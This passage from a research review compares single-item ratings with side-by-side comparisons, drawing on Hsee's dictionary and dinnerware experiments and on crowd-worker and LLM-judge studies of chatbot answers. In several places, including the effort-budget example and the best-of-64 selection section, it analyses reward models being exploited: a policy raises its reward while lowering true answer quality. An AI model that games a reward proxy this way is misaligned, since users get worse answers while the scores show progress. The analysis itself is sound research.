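The scores allow a better guess. Suppose the strict and lenient judges from the table again score without noise. If the strict judge gets A and the lenient judge gets B, A scores 4 and B scores 6, so the wrong item leads by two points. If they swap, A scores 7 and B scores 3, so the right item leads by four. Always choosing the higher score is correct in one of the two cases, which is no better than chance. If we instead choose the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap, say 60% for a gap of two and 70% for a gap of four,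 we choose A 40% of the time under the first assignment and 70% under the second, an average of 55%.

The method works for any pair of increasing scales. Suppose the strict judge's score for A is lower than the lenient judge's score for B. Both judges score A above B, so from highest to lowest the scores are lenient on A, lenient on B, strict on A and strict on B. The gap between the top and bottom scores, which favours the right item, is always larger than the gap between the middle two, which favours the wrong one. Large gaps are therefore more reliable than small ones, even when we know nothing else about the judges.

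The gain can be very small, because an adversary can choose scales that make the two gaps nearly equal. The result also supports keeping scores a developer already has, but not collecting scores instead of comparisons, because in the same noiseless setting one judge who saw both items would choose the better one every time.

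## Dictionaries and dinnerware: preferences that reverse when options are seen alone

Under Thurstone's model, ratings and comparisons put two items in the same order if each item makes the same impression alone as beside the other. In the 1990s, psychologists found pairs of options for which this assumption fails in a predictable direction. One option gets the higher value when each person judges only one of the pair (separate evaluation), and the other does when each person judges both side by side (joint evaluation).

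### The experiments

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music students planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Each student randomly received one of three questionnaires, describing the first dictionary, the second, or both, and wrote down how much they would pay for each dictionary described.

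Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, and the difference was 7.11 times its standard error. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the like-new copy, but that difference was only 1.69 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one as large about one time in ten. The evidence for a reversal is stronger because it rests on how much the gap between the offers for the two dictionaries changed between students who saw both and students who saw one, and that change was 4.56 times its standard error.

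All the students answered in dollars, so the form of the question stayed the same and only the context changed. Differences in generosity between students don't explain the result either, because random assignment spread generous students across the three questionnaires.

Each option in the dictionary experiment was better in one respect, but *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) later tested pairs in which one option was plainly better. In one experiment, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach in Chicago. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. In a second version, 98 students saw life-size drawings without measurements, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup.

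In another experiment, 104 students priced dinnerware at a clearance sale in a shop where sets normally cost $30 to $60. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so 31 of its 40 pieces were intact.

| Option | Mean price, seen alone | Mean price, side by side |
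|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Larger serving in life-size drawing | $1.80 | $2.02 |
| Smaller serving in life-size drawing | $2.23 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

In all three experiments, participants priced the worse option higher than the better one when they saw each alone, and lower when they saw the two side by side. All of these differences were statistically significant. With the dinnerware, most of the change came from the larger set, whose price rose by $8.78 when students could also see the smaller one. With the ice cream in measured cups, most of the change came from the overfilled cup, whose price fell by 70 cents.

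Hsee also found the effect on an ordinary rating scale. He asked 83 students to rate a friend's generosity from 0 to 6. The friend had given them either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50 or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The friend who gave the cheaper gift, the scarf, scored 5.63, and the friend who gave the coat scored 5.00. This experiment had no side-by-side version.

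The evidence that people misjudge options seen alone has held up better than the evidence that comparison corrects the error. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023), Vonasch, Hung and colleagues report that their replication of the 1998 experiments mostly succeeded. They gave the numbers in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a meeting of SIPS, a society for improving psychological research. With 403 participants, the preference for the lesser option in separate evaluation appeared in all three experiments. Its size, in standard deviations, was 0.76 for dinnerware (originally 0.97), 0.32 for ice cream (originally 0.74) and 0.99 for the scarf (originally 0.70). They found weaker support for the claim that people rank the options correctly when they see them side by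 side.

### Why the dinnerware result is a violation of dominance

A buyer can sensibly prefer the like-new dictionary for its looks or the longer one for looking up obscure terms. The reversal shows that the two sets of prices don't fit a single scale, but it doesn't show which set to trust.

The separate prices for the dinnerware are in the wrong order, whatever the joint prices turn out to be, because the larger set dominates the smaller one. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. The buyer of the larger set can throw away the nine broken pieces and still own everything in the smaller set, plus six cups and a saucer. Apart from the small trouble of throwing things away, buyers have no reason to value the smaller set more, whatever their taste in crockery.

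As Hsee points out, none of the students who saw only one set violated dominance, because they didn't know about the other set. The violation appears only when someone compares the two groups' averages. But a developer who trains a reward model on single-item ratings makes this kind of comparison, and the model learns a ranking that no annotator expressed.

In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, List (2002) reported the same pattern for bundles of baseball cards, where the larger bundle again contained the smaller one. Close parallels among chatbot answers are harder to find. A buyer can see which saucers are broken, but a reader often can't tell which sentences in an answer are false, so an answer with 31 true statements and nine false ones does not dominate an answer with 24 true ones. The parallel is closer when an answer's weak parts are harmless and easy to spot, such as a few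 dull suggestions at the end of a good list.

### The evaluability hypothesis

In Hsee's explanation, an attribute is easy to evaluate if the judge knows enough about it to tell, without a comparison, whether a given value is good or bad. Most people know that a torn cover is bad, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, even though they understand the number and know that more is better.

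Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, first consider how knowledge about a single attribute affects a judge's evaluations. A judge who knows only that higher is better will, on average, treat any value as neutral. A judge who also knows the average value can sort options into good and bad, but will hardly distinguish between two good ones. A judge who knows the best and worst possible values can judge each option by where it falls between them.

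In a test of these predictions, 294 students rated a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college on a scale from 0 to 10. Each student saw one applicant with one score on an unfamiliar exam. Some knew nothing else about the exam, some knew that the average score was 1,250, and some knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

| What the raters knew | Exam score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
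|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Ratings of the worst and best applicants differed by 0.71 points when raters knew nothing about the exam and by 5.26 points when they knew its range. The smaller gap reflects a systematic error, so adding raters would not remove it.

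Most real options differ on more than one attribute, and one option may be better on an attribute that is hard to judge alone while the other is better on an easy one. In separate evaluation, the hard attribute barely affects the ratings, so the option with the better easy attribute is rated higher. In joint evaluation, judges can see that 20,000 entries is twice as many as 10,000, so the hard attribute gains weight. The easy attribute gains less, because judges could already assess it. If the hard attribute matters enough, the order reverses. The hypothesis therefore predicts that any reversal in joint evaluation will favor the option that is better on the hard attribute.

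Hsee tested this with two applicants for a programming job that used a language called KY. One had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. The 112 participants, students at the university that had awarded the grades, said they understood the grades much better than the number of programs. When the applicants were shown together, participants offered the experienced one $33,200 a year and the other $31,200. When each was shown alone, they offered the experienced one $26,800 and the other $32,700.

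This result fits the hypothesis, but grades and experience differ in many ways besides how easy they are to judge. In a stronger test, Hsee changed only what people knew. Two CD players differed in capacity, which students understood, and in "total harmonic distortion", a measure of sound quality that they did not. The better-sounding player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the larger one held 20 and had 0.01%. Without further information, students offered more for the better-sounding player when they saw both side by side ($228 against $204), but more for the larger one when they saw only one ($256 against $212). Other students also read one sentence saying that distortion ranges from 0.002% to 0.012% on most players, and their preference did not reverse. They offered more for the better-sounding player both side by side ($222 against $186) and alone ($222 against $177).

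The same account explains the dinnerware result. The number of intact pieces is hard to judge alone, but it is easy to see whether a set is complete. Likewise, the ice cream buyers could not easily judge 7 or 8 ounces, but they could see how full the cup was. In each case people compared the option with the nearest reference, the size of the set or cup, and the better option had the larger reference.

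Hsee and colleagues also cite a finding about teaching that resembles the problem of rating chatbots. In experiments that the psychologist Herbert Marsh summarised, students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who presented little substance than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh suggested that students can judge expressiveness on its own but have no standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that students who compared lectures would respond more to the content.

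Hsee's students each saw a single option, whereas annotators often rate one response after another. Hsee and colleagues describe separate and joint evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because people who judge options in sequence remember the earlier ones. Expertise also helps, and Hsee expects that people in the ice cream business would price 8 ounces above 7 even in separate evaluation. An experienced annotator who has read many answers to similar questions may know how complete a good answer is. Guidelines with examples of poor and excellent answers could also make completeness easier to judge, as the range of distortion values did for distortion in the CD players. The effect should be largest for occasional users who rate a single answer on an unfamiliar subject.

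### Two older kinds of reversal

Psychologists had already found preference reversals with other causes. The best known, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, involves two gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a larger prize. People often choose the first gamble but demand a higher price to sell the second. The usual explanation is that an attribute gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer, so the size of the prize matters more when people name a price. Here the question changes from a choice to a price, whereas in Hsee's experiments its form stays the same.

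Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic reported another kind of preference reversal in 1988. Participants considered two candidates for a job as a production engineer, one with a technical score of 86 and a human relations score of 76, the other with 78 and 91. Most chose the first candidate. Other participants saw the same candidates with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their numbers typically implied a preference for the second candidate. Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give the most important attribute, in this case technical skill, more weight when they choose than when they match values. Participants saw both candidates in both tasks, so the reversal did not come from seeing options alone. Their explanation also does not account for the reversal with the CD players, because learning the range of distortion does not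 make sound quality more important.

Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers often disagree. This may be because ratings are given to each answer alone, but it may also be because the two tasks ask different questions. An experiment by Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson, which Hsee and colleagues also discuss, shows that changing the question can by itself reverse people's preferences. People who saw several products together and chose one favoured cheap goods such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated the same products together favoured a $179 Panasonic.

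### An illustration with an effort budget

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the weights that judges use could steer a policy. Suppose that a policy has 10 units of effort to spend on each answer. It spends p units on polish, which annotators judge easily, and c units on completeness, which they find hard to judge alone. Returns diminish, so that the value of an answer is

value = w₁ × √p + w₂ × √c

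where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on polish and completeness. The best split has p/c = (w₁/w₂)². Suppose that the true weights are 0.3 for polish and 0.7 for completeness, but that annotators use 0.8 and 0.2 in separate evaluation, and 0.4 and 0.6 in joint evaluation. The reward model learns whichever weights the annotators use, and the policy then finds the split with the highest reward.

| Policy | Polish | Completeness | Reward | True value |
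|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (even split) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Trained on separate evaluations | 9.4 | 0.6 | 2.61 | 1.46 |
| Trained on joint evaluations | 3.1 | 6.9 | 2.28 | 2.37 |

Training on separate evaluations raises the reward by 17% and lowers the true value by 35%, which is exploitation in the sense defined earlier. The policy stops putting effort into completeness because it hardly affects the reward, but it doesn't deceive anyone about how complete its answers are. Training on joint evaluations improves the answers, although the weights are still slightly wrong.

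The outcome depends on the assumption that the joint weights are closer to the truth. If the separate weights were true, the policy trained on joint evaluations would lower the true value from 2.24 to 1.93, and the policy trained on separate evaluations would produce the best possible answers.

### Which mode is right

Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is better in most cases, because it makes trade-offs explicit. They cite a study by Deborah Frisch and Steven Jones, who asked people about recent decisions that had turned out very well or very badly. The two kinds of decisions differed most in whether people had considered alternatives. Basu and Savani (2017), in *Choosing one at a time*, likewise found that people make better decisions when they see the options together than one after another.

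But the dinnerware example may make joint evaluation look better than it is. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) develop a theory in which options are easier to compare the closer one comes to dominating the other. By this measure, the two dinnerware sets are unusually easy to compare side by side. It is harder to compare two chatbot answers when one is more accurate and the other is clearer.

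Joint evaluation can also make people attend to differences that will not matter later. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop selling two equally expensive pairs of loudspeakers, of which the uglier pair sounds slightly better. Customers can hear the difference in the shop and may buy the ugly pair. At home they have nothing to compare the sound with, but they see the speakers every day. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options overestimate how much the differences between them will affect their happiness. A later replication by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, supports part of this. People in joint evaluation overpredicted the effect of differences in quantity, such as selling 160 copies of a book instead of 80, but not of differences in kind.

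In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable. Separate evaluation leads people to neglect attributes they cannot assess, and joint evaluation can give too much weight to attributes that hardly affect their experience, or to the contrast between the options shown. On this view, even the larger dictionary may be the wrong choice. A Marginal Revolution blog post about Sunstein's argument, *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), points out that 20,000 entries make a dictionary heavier and slower to search, which could outweigh the benefit of the occasional rare word.

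Each mode also lends itself to manipulation. When buyers will judge a product alone, its seller can improve the features they assess easily and spend less on the rest. If the product will appear beside a rival's, the seller can advertise an impressive number that matters little, as in the blog post's example of a computer screen with 1.073 billion colour combinations next to one with 16.7 million. A policy trained on comparisons could likewise gain by making answers longer or listing more items, if these act as distractor features. Sunstein concludes that the right mode depends on the purpose, and that "global evaluation", roughly judging with the whole range of options in view, would often be much better but is often not feasible.

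For chatbots, the suitability of separate evaluation depends on the quality being measured. Users normally read one answer at a time, so separate evaluation is probably a good way to measure how pleasant an answer is to read. It is probably less suitable when an answer has consequences that the reader doesn't notice. Someone who asks which medicines are safe to combine can be harmed by an omission even if the answer seemed satisfactory, and seeing a more complete answer beside it might have revealed the omission.

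### Whether reversals can be rational

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, dispute the assumption that reversals show people to be inconsistent. They argue that the usual test of coherence requires a person to rank options in the same order in every context, which is reasonable only if every context provides the same information. The contexts in these experiments provide different information. A student who has never heard of a programming language learns something from each applicant about how much experience is typical, so a student who sees two applicants learns more than a student who sees one.

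Sher and McKenzie tested this in 2014 with a version of the programmer problem. Participants saw the applicant with 10 programs, the applicant with 70, or both, and then estimated low, average and high values for the pool of applicants. Their estimates moved towards whatever they had seen, so 70 programs seemed more ordinary to people who had seen only that applicant. The researchers then gave these estimates as background information to a second group, in which everyone evaluated one applicant alone. The salaries this group offered still reproduced the reversal. People who received estimates from participants who had seen both applicants offered more to the experienced one, as joint evaluators do. Different beliefs about the pool were therefore enough to produce the reversal, without any change in how people weigh experience against grades.

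This reply weakens the charge that the judges are incoherent. They may all have the same stable values and apply them sensibly to different evidence, in which case, McKenzie and colleagues argue, no preference has reversed. The reply is a much weaker defense of using the ratings as training data. If annotators infer the normal level of completeness partly from the one answer on the screen, each answer makes its own level of completeness look normal. The scores are then on different scales, and a reward model that treats them as if they were on one scale will undervalue completeness, even if every annotator was reasonable.

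According to McKenzie and colleagues, joint evaluation is preferable when the options shown are representative of the wider range, but may not be when they are misleading. If most applicants had written thousands of programs, the difference between 10 and 70 would be trivial, but a judge who saw only those two applicants might think it decisive. Two answers from the same chatbot could similarly mislead an annotator if both omit something a good answer would contain.

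The information argument applies only partly to the dinnerware. A student who sees the 40-piece set may infer that sets usually have 40 usable pieces, which makes 31 look poor, while a student who sees the 24-piece set may infer that 24 is normal. These inferences could make both prices reasonable, and they fit Hsee's remark that nobody knowingly preferred the worse set. Students might also infer from the breakages that the other pieces have hidden damage. That would explain the low price of the larger set but not the reversal, because students who saw both sets also knew about the breakages and still offered more for the larger one.

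Even if every student's inferences were reasonable, the resulting order is still wrong. In the dictionary and programmer cases, one can defend separate evaluation by arguing that people who saw only one option gave a legitimate weight to condition or grades. That defense fails for the dinnerware, because no legitimate weighting ranks the 24 pieces above a set that contains them. A policy rewarded according to the prices from separate evaluation could start with the larger set, discard all the cups and saucers, including the seven intact ones, and gain $9.44 in reward.

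## The same chatbot answers rated and compared by crowd workers

Psychologists chose the dictionaries and dinnerware because they expected a reversal, so those experiments don't show how often ratings and comparisons conflict on ordinary chatbot answers. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover made the first direct test in *Peering Through Preferences*, released in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They reported that ratings and comparisons conflicted on about 60% of pairs. Most of those conflicts involve a tie, and different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so the figure is weaker evidence that individual judges are incoherent than it seems.

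### How the workers judged the answers

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. It wrote five answers to each of 5,200 instructions. Bansal and colleagues then drew 500 pairs at random for people to judge, with both answers in each pair responding to the same instruction. The answers averaged about 50 words.

Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each of the 1,000 answers on its own from 1 to 7, while others saw pairs of answers and chose the better one. Four workers judged each answer and each pair, which produced 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. Both groups received the same guidelines, which asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement. Workers comparing answers could also press a button marked "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)".

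To check whether the two protocols agreed, the researchers used the responses of three of the four workers for each item. They averaged each answer's three ratings, rounded the average to a whole number, and counted the answer with the higher number as the winner. For the comparisons, they took the majority vote. The protocols agreed on a pair only if both produced the same winner or both produced a tie.

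Rounding affects which pairs count as ties. Two answers with average ratings of 4.67 and 5.33 tie because both averages round to 5. Answers averaging 5.33 and 5.67 are only half as far apart, but their averages round to 5 and 6, so the second answer wins.

### Ties and reversals in the 60% figure

The human results, as percentages of the 500 pairs, were:

| Result from the ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
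|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two protocols agreed on 40.6% of pairs. On another 45.0%, one produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners on only 14.2%. Both protocols produced a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in 34% of these (about 71 of 207). Because the sample is small, that 34% has a wide margin of error, from roughly 28% to 41%.

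The paper's text gives disagreement rates of 58% for humans and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that judged pairs the same way, but its tables imply that these two figures are swapped. The tables are probably right, because an appendix also lists 58% for GPT-3.5.

Some agreement would occur even if the ratings had nothing to do with the comparisons. Ratings produced a tie on 40.8% of pairs and comparisons on 30.9%, so by chance both would do so on 0.408 × 0.309, or 12.6%. Adding the corresponding products for the two answers gives

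0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.33

The observed agreement of 40.6% is therefore only about eight percentage points above chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.11. On pairs where both protocols produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Ties mean different things in the two protocols. When workers rate answers, a tie occurs if two answers happen to get the same score. This was common because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, so most had one of only three possible scores. When workers compare answers, they have to decide that the two are equal, and here the button discouraged that choice. The tie rates differed so much that the protocols could have agreed on at most 90% of pairs.

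People also disagree about ties when they all use the same protocol. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and another chose an answer. In Bansal's data the share is 76%. Disagreements in which people prefer opposite answers matter more for training, because they push a reward model's scores in opposite directions.

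### Thirteen workers for each protocol

Bansal and colleagues had 13 workers give all the ratings and another 13 give all the comparisons. Any conflict between the two sets of judgements could therefore reflect the protocol, differences between the people, or both. They repeated the analysis with different selections of three workers per item, and the disagreement rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. This shows that the rate is stable for these workers, but it can't separate the two causes.

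The researchers also measured how well a fourth worker's comparison matched the majority of the other three, giving one point for the same verdict and half a point if only one side called the answers equal. The average was 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). Agreement was therefore about the same when both the people and the protocol changed as when only the people changed. However, 62.7% is a somewhat low benchmark because one worker is noisier than a panel. Two panels of three that both compared the answers would probably agree more than that, so the protocol may still have some effect.

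Random error could account for all the reversals. If each panel picks the better answer 78% of the time and their errors are independent, the two panels will name opposite winners in 34% of cases (2 × 0.78 × 0.22), even when both protocols measure the same thing.

Errors of this size are plausible because the answers in many pairs were close in quality. The average gap between the ratings was 1.58 points on pairs where both protocols gave the same winner and 1.28 points where they gave opposite winners. The second gap is not much more than the 1.08 points by which one worker's rating typically differed from the average of the other three. Workers comparing answers also agreed less with each other on pairs where the protocols conflicted. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, found similar noise in comparisons of news summaries. Raters saw five pairs of summaries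 of the same article, always from the same two models, and consistently favoured one model only 46% of the time.

Other evidence suggests that differences between people don't explain everything. Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) had graduate-level students compare answers that all came from one model. Different students judged the same pair, with the answers in opposite orders, and disagreed on 33.2% of pairs, counting ties, which is far below 59.4%. But the students took about ten minutes over each pair, and crowd workers may have been less careful.

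If the protocols measure different things, raters should favor some feature of the answers more under one than under the other. Bansal and colleagues tested length and found no such difference. The winners and losers of comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and answers rated 7 were about as long as answers rated 3. The researchers had capped Alpaca's output at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the test provides little evidence about long answers.

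### Scores given side by side

The researchers also had workers view both answers together and score each from 1 to 7, so that only the context differed from the single-item ratings. These scores implied a different winner than the separate scores did in 58% of 500 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues conclude that annotators attend to different qualities when they see an answer alone than when they see it beside another.

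That is possible, but the result lacks a baseline. A second round of separate ratings might also have disagreed with the first on more than half the pairs, because the ratings were noisy and often tied. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that in most widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so existing data seldom supply such a baseline. The crowd-worker study also doesn't compare the side-by-side scores with the direct choices, which would have isolated the effect of the question's form.

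### What the workers wrote

For 50 instructions, the researchers asked workers to explain their judgements, again with separate groups for ratings and comparisons. One instruction required a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used each of two characters' names once. Neither answer contained a blank. The raters gave the shorter answer 4, 4 and 5, and gave the longer one, which broke more of the rules, 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison".

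Another instruction asked what the video game series *Age of Empires* was and supplied a paragraph about it. One answer paraphrased the paragraph, and the other copied it word for word until it reached the length limit. All three workers who compared the answers chose the copy, praising its detail. But the raters gave the paraphrase an average of 5 and the copy an average of 4. One rater gave the copy a 2 because it only repeated the input.

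In both examples the ratings look more sensible than the comparisons. This is consistent with the evaluability hypothesis, the idea that people neglect qualities they can't judge without a reference. The instruction supplied a reference, a list of rules in one case and the source paragraph in the other, so workers could spot the faults in an answer seen alone. When they saw two answers, some focused on which was livelier or fuller and overlooked the instruction.

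A few examples can't establish a general pattern, and *Peering Through Preferences* is inconsistent about whether rating or comparing favours denser answers. Its abstract states that annotators rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. In the fill-in-the-blank example, however, the researchers say that workers who compared the answers favoured the denser one, while raters penalised it for its density.

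Ratings and comparisons agreed when one answer was plainly wrong. For a question about Manchester United's leading goal scorer, one answer correctly named Wayne Rooney and the other gave a false name. The raters gave the correct answer a 7 and the false one a 1, and all three workers who compared the two chose the correct one.

### When the same people use both protocols

Later studies removed the main confound by having the same people judge the same items in more than one way. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 business professionals to judge six chatbots' long answers to 413 questions about European business decisions. For each question, two of the professionals each scored all six answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities and ranked them by preference.

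Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two orderings, was 0.77 between an expert's ranking and the same expert's scores. Ignoring ties, this means about 12% of pairs were reversed. Tau between two experts' rankings was 0.34, which implies that 33% of pairs were reversed. This is almost the same as the 34% in Bansal's data, where both the people and the protocol changed.

The comparison suggests that differences between people could account for much of the conflict that Bansal and colleagues found. However, it does not test single-item ratings. The scores are closer to joint evaluation, because each expert judged all six answers to a question and could adjust each score with the other answers in mind. The experts may also have kept their rankings in line with the scores they had just given. The study shows that asking for a ranking instead of scores changes little when the same person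 has seen all the answers.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, varied whether raters saw translations alone or in pairs. The same three professional translators judged each translation under three protocols. In the first, they marked errors in one translation at a time, and a formula turned the number and severity of the errors into a score. In the second, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and stated a preference on a five-point scale, without marking errors.

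The table shows how well the translators agreed on which translation was better, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Languages | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was low throughout. Comparison clearly improved it only for English to German, and only when the translators also marked errors. In both language pairs, the protocols whose results matched least well were one-at-a-time marking and direct preference. The same people used both, so differences between people can't explain the mismatch, although ordinary slips still could.

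The error marks give the clearest evidence that seeing items alone makes judgements inconsistent. Two translations of the same passage often contain the same mistake, and a consistent translator should mark it in both. For Chinese to English, the marks matched 27% of the time when translators saw the translations separately and 67% when they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Part of the improvement carried over to translations they had not seen side by side, perhaps because comparing had made their standards clearer.

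These inconsistencies had little effect on the overall results. Song and colleagues found that all three protocols ranked the translation systems stably, which suggests that most of the missed errors averaged out over many passages. Randomly missed errors would also average out in a reward model, but these were not entirely random, because raters found more accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English translations when they viewed them side by side.

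Art experts also agreed more when they compared works than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting rate 150 works from 1 to 5 on several qualities and then, after a two-day rest, compare them in pairs. Five experts judged each category of painting. All five agreed on 28.7% of the pairs when the researchers turned the ratings into winners and ties, and on 42.4% of the same pairs when the experts compared them directly.

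Before rating, the experts studied reference paintings for the different score levels, and they could look at them again at any time. Their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, so the examples did not give them a common standard. Some of the advantage of comparison may come from familiarity with the paintings, because every expert rated them before comparing them. Comparison also took about 108 of the experts' 115 hours.

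Zhao and colleagues' figures measure agreement between experts within each protocol, so they don't show how often an expert's ratings contradicted that expert's own choices. The paper also mistakenly says that the same annotators provided Bansal's ratings and comparisons.

### LLM judges that rate and compare

Using one LLM as the judge for both protocols removes differences between annotators. GPT-3.5 rated and compared Alpaca's answers for 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and comparisons agreed on 42% of pairs, where chance would give 38%. On another 49%, one protocol produced a tie and the other named a winner. The two protocols named opposite winners on the remaining 9%, which is 38% of the pairs where both named a winner.

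GPT-3.5's ties don't mean the same thing as the human workers' ties, because the researchers instructed it to choose one of the two answers. They ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the choice changed, which happened on 47% of pairs. Many of these ties may reflect sensitivity to order more than a judgement that the answers were equally good. In a smaller test with GPT-4, a stronger model, ratings and comparisons still disagreed on 50% of pairs.

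Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 newer models and 650 questions. They built one set of answers from six models of very different ability and another from six attempts by a single model. On the varied set, the judges' scores agreed with their own choices on 46% to 78% of pairs. On the similar set, agreement was at most 42%. GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement on both sets.

The similar set is closer to a reward model's training data, where all the candidates come from one policy. Similar answers get the same score more often, so ties may again explain part of the drop.

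### Selecting the best of 64 answers

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of protocol affects a trained system. They had too few human judgements for training, so they fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The baseline was an answer picked at random from the same 64.

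Human workers then judged these answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In the comparison protocol, they saw both answers and chose one. In the rating protocol, they scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score won. A tie counted as half a win in both protocols.

| How the answer was selected | Win rate, human comparison | Gain over baseline, human comparison | Gain over baseline, human rating |
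|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% | – | – |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared answers, but trailed the one trained on ratings by 0.7 points when people rated them. A developer who had collected only human ratings would have concluded that the choice of training data made no difference.

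Bansal and colleagues call this evaluation inconsistency and argue that each evaluation protocol favours the system trained with the same protocol. The human results support only part of this claim. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 5.9-point lead is about twice its standard error, and the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. Noise in an evaluation also makes real differences look smaller. If ratings are simply the noisier measure, selection by the model trained on comparisons could be better even though the ratings are too imprecise to detect it.

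The pattern is stronger when GPT-3.5 is the evaluator. In a further test with both reward models based on RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, training on ratings led by 5.7 points when GPT-3.5 rated the answers and trailed by 3.4 when it compared them. Noise can shrink a lead but does not, on average, reverse it. The training loss did not explain the result either. When the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, training on ratings still led by 46% to 42% when answers were rated and trailed by 45% to 47.3% when they were compared.

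However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data. A reward model that has learned how GPT-3.5 rates answers should select ones that GPT-3.5 rates highly, whatever their quality. The win rates are consistent with exploitation of an LLM judge's ratings, but they can't establish it because the researchers had no independent measure of the answers' quality.

The human evaluations show no clear exploitation. Selecting answers with the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by about five points under both human comparison and human rating. This selection seems to have improved the answers, though by less than selection with the other reward model. Inconsistencies among the human workers could not have caused the difference, because none of their judgements were used in training.

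Human comparisons can be biased too. If workers comparing answers tend to reward detail even when an answer has copied it, as in the *Age of Empires* example, the 45.1% may overstate the improvement. Counting factual errors or violated instructions in the selected answers would help to check this. Varying the number of candidates would also help, because a single test with 64 can't show whether selecting from more candidates would keep improving the answers or start to make them worse, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

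## Whether repeated judgements agree with themselves

When ratings and comparisons produce different winners, the two protocols may measure different things, or annotators may be inconsistent under both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know each protocol's test-retest reliability, which is how consistently the same annotators judge the same items on two occasions.

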